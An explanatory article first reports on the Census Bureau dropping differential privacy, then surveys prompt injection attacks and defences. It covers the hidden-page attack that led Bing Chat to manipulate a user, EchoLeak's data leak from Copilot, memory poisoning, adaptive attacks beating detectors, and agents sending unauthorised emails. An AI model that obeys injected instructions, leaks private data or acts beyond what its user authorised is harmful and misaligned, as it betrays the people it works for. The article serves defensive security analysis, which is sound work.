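An agency could notice this and withhold one of the totals, so the example doesn't prove that the Census Bureau will leak data. The bureau's leaders also said in August that reconstructing individual responses remained unacceptable. But a census produces an enormous number of overlapping tables, and checking every combination is much harder than checking five. Differential privacy limits the total risk from all of them. One question the bureau hasn't answered, according to Hart, is what method will replace this accounting.

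The harm will fall mostly on small places and groups. John Abowd, who led the Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, said the 2030 data for drawing voting districts would need a complete redesign, and that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the bureau might not be able to publish data for counties with only a few hundred people.

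Dwork and her co-signers also call the order political. They connect it to Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and to a think tank that had complained differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. The motive doesn't determine whether the policy is good, but the order came without the public consultation Jarosz would have expected for such a change.

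### The order's status in December 2026

The order remains in force and applies only to new products. The Census Bureau says it hasn't discontinued any products. A set of employment statistics will keep its noise until the bureau revises agreements with about a dozen states that require it, and the bureau expects the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, to comply fully by 2029.

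In August the bureau postponed the survey's one-year estimates for 2025 without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, objected in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bureau released the estimates on 29 October, whereas in each of the three previous years they had come out in the first half of September.

CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data had disappeared. That is reassuring, but the test was easy because most of these estimates cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, and critics worry mainly about much smaller ones. The bureau may also still use internal files that already contain noise, so the October tables don't show what the survey will look like when it fully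 complies.

The five-year estimates, which include much smaller areas, will be a better test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could revoke the order before that census, but by then the bureau would have spent more than two years designing it without differential privacy.

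## Prompt injection from demonstration to product defences

Defences against prompt injection reached products without a proof that they work, but much faster than the formal differential-privacy guarantee in Google's keyboard, which came almost 16 years after Dwork and her colleagues published the definition. The engineer Riley Goodside posted examples of prompt injection in September 2022, and 18 months later Microsoft was offering its customers a detector. Companies have since added many more defences, and several of these companies still say the problem is unsolved.

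### From a translation trick to Bing Chat

Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. He then tried adding increasingly stern warnings to his own prompt. The developer Simon Willison described the examples and named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

In these early examples, the attackers were the model's own users. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that a stranger could supply the malicious text instead. They hid instructions in web pages on their own computer and opened the pages beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. On one page, they instructed the chatbot to find out the user's real name. It asked friendly questions about the user's work, then offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker.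 The researchers had not told it which persuasion techniques to use.

Other pages made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly or avoid a particular newspaper. The researchers also built a mock email assistant, and an incoming message made it send copies of that message to the user's contacts. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it obeyed similar text from a web page.

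Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often the attacks worked, though they said that many succeeded on the first attempt. An attack on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft but had no fix to suggest. They doubted that filters would stop disguised instructions and found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution.

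### Why instructions and data get mixed up

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

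A language model has no separate channel for commands. The application joins the developer's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any retrieved documents $d$ into one sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly computes

$$P(\text{next token} \mid s, u, d).$$

Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens in the same sequence, and text in $d$ can influence anything the model writes. A model may learn in training to give less weight to instructions in $d$, but nothing in the software enforces this. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and others in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep the two parts separate.

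Even if a model could recognise every instruction in a document, it could not determine from that alone which ones to follow. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should mention this instruction but not act on it. But if the user has told the agent to follow all the instructions in the document, it should send the report.

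### Marking untrusted text and training the model

The easiest defences to add keep the single stream and try to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer. *Spotlighting*, which Microsoft researchers published in March 2024, marks the untrusted text. The application can put delimiters around a document, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole document, and it instructs the model in the prompt to treat the marked text as data. The researchers reported that attack success fell from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent on GPT models. The main drawback is some extra text to process, although the encoded version also needs a model capable enough to decode it. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting more than 95 per cent of the time.

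Model developers can also train a model to rank its instructions. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy*, from April 2024, puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools or web pages. OpenAI trains the model on examples in which these levels conflict and rewards it for following the higher one. It first used the method in GPT-4o mini. In tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, existing attacks succeeded against that model 68 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 75 per cent on another.

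Two academic methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train models specifically to resist prompt injection. StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate the instruction from the data. Ordinary software removes these tokens from incoming documents so that an attacker can't forge the boundary, and fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one to the user's request and one to an injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. Both papers reported attack success rates near zero. When other researchers used the models' gradients to design attacks, the success rate was between 80 and 100 per cent against StruQ, and 46 and 88 per cent against SecAlign on two benchmarks.

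Only someone who can retrain the model can use these methods, and the training may have side effects. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested a Llama model with and without SecAlign on thousands of invented work emails. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent shouldn't have replied to any of them. The ordinary model replied to about half, and the SecAlign model replied to more than 85 per cent.

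In a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model followed any, but the SecAlign model warned the user about only 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary model. The first of these results partly reflects an ambiguous set-up, because the developer's prompt let the agent act if a request matched a verifiable company policy. That permission may conflict with what SecAlign trains the model to do.

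### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that looks for injections before the main model reads the text. Microsoft's is called Prompt Shields, Meta's is Prompt Guard and Google Cloud's is Model Armor. A company can add a detector without changing its model or redesigning its product, but it adds some delay and produces the false alarms described earlier.

Defences that score well on standard tests may do worse against other attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69 per cent of the attacks on another benchmark. In the re-test of 12 defences, adaptive attacks got past both Prompt Guard and Model Armor more than 90 per cent of the time.

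Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two versions of Prompt Guard on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling these emails from the neutral ones; guessing scores 0.5. No detector could have done this properly from the email alone, because the answer depends on what the user authorised. The result is therefore a fair criticism of relying on such detectors, but not evidence that they are bad at spotting more obvious attacks.

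In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. This is true of an attacker who can keep trying against a valuable target, but a detector can still protect many users from attackers who send everyone the same message.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

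Other defences limit what a model can do if it obeys an injection. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a *quarantined* model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them.

To summarise an email, the privileged model sends the software a command to fetch it and store it under a name such as VAR1. The quarantined model takes the text of VAR1 as input and generates a summary, which the software stores as VAR2. The privileged model, which receives neither text, then sends a command to show VAR2 to the user. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

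It also has a security flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025 when they introduced CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
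2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it opens the notes, it attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the two details. The program can require the address to have the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions won't fit.
4. The interpreter tags the address as something that came from the notes.
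5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the recipient is trusted, it sends the document. If not, it can ask the user.

An attacker who tampered with the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. Under the original dual-model pattern, the assistant would follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker. CaMeL would catch this at the last step. But if the notes named the wrong document and Bob was allowed to read it, a policy that checked only the recipient would still allow the document to be sent.

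With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent. The benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing the policies and keeping them up to date, or the risk that users who see too many requests for approval will start approving everything.

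### FIDES and the price of strict rules

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both were, and

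$$\text{readers}(x,y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. Under the strictest policy, the agent can send the summary only to Ben and Cat, and only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

An agent under these rules can do very little once it has read an untrusted email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but leaves trusted data visible to the main model. It can also pass a small amount of information from the hidden text to the main model. If a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting, a quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. An attacker could cause a wrong answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

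The restriction weakens if the main model asks many such questions. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so $n$ answers carry up to $n\log_2 k$ bits. A hundred yes-or-no answers could hold about 12 8-bit characters of text.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers examined and rejected them. The checks also made the agents less useful when nobody was attacking. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed.

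| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 per cent. FIDES did 8 points better than an ordinary agent with the same checks added, and OpenAI's stronger o1 model increased this advantage to 16 points. But few companies would accept a 34-point drop in task completion. Some of the drop was intentional. In over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES often blocks such tasks because it can't distinguish the user's file from an attacker's.

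The perfect security result also depended on every label being correct. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which types of data attackers will use, so it may fail to mark one as untrusted.

### What these designs leave open

CaMeL and FIDES control an agent's actions, but neither stops an injection from making a summary false. A user who bases a decision on that summary can still be harmed. Both designs also treat the user's own request as trustworthy, so they don't protect someone whom an attacker has persuaded to paste in harmful text.

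An agent's choice of action can also leak data. Suppose an agent emails one supplier if a confidential budget is above a certain figure and another if it is below. Neither email mentions the budget, but a supplier who knows the rule and receives an email learns whether the budget is above or below that figure. The guarantee for FIDES does not cover leaks of this kind, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated two of them in their own system. The formal analysis *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that tracking data with tags is not enough for every plan if the tags ignore these choices.

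An agent's long-term memory creates another gap. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to store a harmful rule. The assistant still produced the summary the user wanted, but the rule affected later conversations. If a system treats its own memory as trusted, an instruction from an untrusted document can become trusted once it is stored there.

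### EchoLeak

The best-known injection flaw in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Labs made public in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's emails and files to answer questions. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private information it had access to. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

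EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection detector and its restrictions on links. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no victims among them. The flaw received a CVE number. The fix blocked this way of getting data out of Copilot, but the underlying model still could not tell instructions from data.

Part of the danger was already public in 2023, when Willison warned that an assistant could leak data through a link or an image address and advised developers to allow only approved destinations. EchoLeak suggests that this advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because an approved destination may pass the data on elsewhere.

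### What companies have shipped

All five companies in the table have released some protection. Several of these are tools for outside developers, so their release doesn't show that the companies' own assistants use them.

| Company | What it has released | What it or its researchers say remains |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, consent prompts, blocks on known leaks, FIDES for developers | Developers should assume that injection will happen |
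| Google | Detectors, link filtering and confirmation prompts in Gemini, and a separate check on the actions of Chrome's agent | CaMeL has not fully solved the problem |
| OpenAI | Models trained on the instruction hierarchy, and limits on the agent in its Atlas browser | A complete solution is unlikely |
| Anthropic | Training against injection, and detectors for Claude's browser agent | No browser agent is immune |
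| Meta | Prompt Guard and SecAlign models for developers | Developers can't yet rely on models to detect and refuse injections |

Microsoft (2025) describes its defences as layers. Spotlighting and carefully written prompts make an injection less likely to work, Prompt Shields is meant to detect it, and consent prompts and fixed blocks limit the damage. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Developers still have to label data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label removes the protection. Microsoft has also described prototypes that use the FIDES approach with the command-line version of GitHub Copilot.

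Google's Chrome team said in December 2025 that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL had partly inspired its design. A second model checks each action the browser agent proposes, and receives a description of the action but not the web page. This is looser than CaMeL because the agent's model still reads the page and chooses what to do.

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison complained that the announcement included little about prompt injection. He then reproduced a fuller account by the company's security chief in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). One defence lets users have the agent browse without access to their logged-in accounts. OpenAI has since said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

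Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, show why a single success rate can mislead. In a test of coding agents that Narisetty and colleagues cite, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 per cent. It therefore seems that attacks succeeded fairly easily in some situations and kept failing in others. A list of the weak situations would be more useful to a developer than the average.

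Meta has also proposed a "Rule of Two" for agents. An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world is especially dangerous, so it should have at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel calls the rule helpful but incomplete, and says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. He also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent could run the commands the attack needed without asking for approval.

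### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Sahar Abdelnabi, who worked on the 2023 Bing Chat demonstrations, now argues with Eugene Bagdasarian that agents may never be completely safe. Suppose an email asks an agent to approve a refund and says that the head of department has agreed. In one possible world this is true, and in another an attacker made it up. If the agent can't check the claim, it sees exactly the same thing in both worlds and must approve the refund with the same probability $p$. Then

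$$\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} + \underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}} = 1.$$

Lowering one of these probabilities raises the other by the same amount, however intelligent the agent is. The proof doesn't show that such pairs of worlds always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it can tell the two worlds apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents take on more work by themselves.

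The trade-off may also be acceptable for some actions. If one such request in 1,000 is an attack and blocking a genuine one costs \$1, blocking them all is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than \$999. A company might therefore reasonably let an agent confirm meetings but require a check before it pays an invoice.

Their experiments suggest that current models are far from this theoretical limit. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an email assistant for users who had not authorised it to send anything. The original emails led it to send a message in 0.67 per cent of cases. A second model then rewrote the emails, with up to 15 rounds of feedback in each of three attempts, and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 cases. The rewritten emails most often made it look as if the user had already given permission. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases and on Gemini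 3 Pro in 92.6 per cent.

Models also took unauthorised actions when nobody was attacking them. Each of 100 invented emails combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of cases and Claude in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, although the older GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12 per cent of cases. Stating a limit is therefore an easy precaution, but the test doesn't show whether it would work against an attacker.

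The 96.7 per cent result is weak evidence against protection by design, because the assistant had no such protection. CaMeL would have planned its steps from the user's request alone. A plan to summarise emails contains no step that sends one, so a forged permission would not have made the assistant send an email. The refund case is harder, since the user wants the agent to act on what an email says. A strict design has to refuse, ask the user or find some way to check the email's claims. The two sides are therefore largely talking about different tasks. Good design can prevent many unauthorised actions when the user's request determines what the agent should do, but it can't establish whether a stranger's email is trustworthy.

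It is less certain how well these designs resist a determined attacker. Their developers mostly tested them on AgentDojo and similar fixed collections of attacks, on which Spotlighting and SecAlign had earlier looked strong. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can relax them during a task, so the researchers designed the attack to persuade that model to permit a harmful action. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

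| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. It did slightly better on banking tasks, by about one extra success in 72 cases. This is encouraging after the re-test that broke most of the 12 defences it covered.

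But it was an easy test. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that followed none of the workspace attacks even without a defence. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, and they think its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not use gradients or try to cause harm through actions that the rules already allowed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, though they are open about these limits. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model for each task.

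### Why companies responded quickly

Prompt injection was unusually easy to demonstrate. Anyone with access to a chatbot could try it without knowing any mathematics, and a screenshot of Bing Chat trying to trick its user needed little explanation. Practitioners who thought attacks on image classifiers looked futuristic could see prompt injection happen in a product they used. The potential harm then grew with agents that can send emails and move money.

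A few companies also supply most of the leading models, so a change at one of them can reach many products. When OpenAI trains a model to rank instructions, every developer who uses that model benefits without installing anything.

Many of the researchers already worked for these companies. Microsoft employees developed Spotlighting, and Zarfati (2024) announced it to the company's cloud customers the month the paper appeared. Microsoft later built it into Prompt Shields. All the researchers behind FIDES worked at Microsoft, which released it to developers a year after the paper. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind and the instruction hierarchy from OpenAI. By contrast, academics who break image classifiers usually have to persuade a company to listen.

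RedMonk, an analyst firm, called the industry's response "tardy" in the title of an interview with Willison. Companies quickly added defences that fit around an existing product, such as detectors and markings, but adaptive attacks have beaten these most thoroughly. Separating the model that plans from the text it reads requires rebuilding the agent, and Microsoft released FIDES, which does this, three years after Willison first described how to do it.
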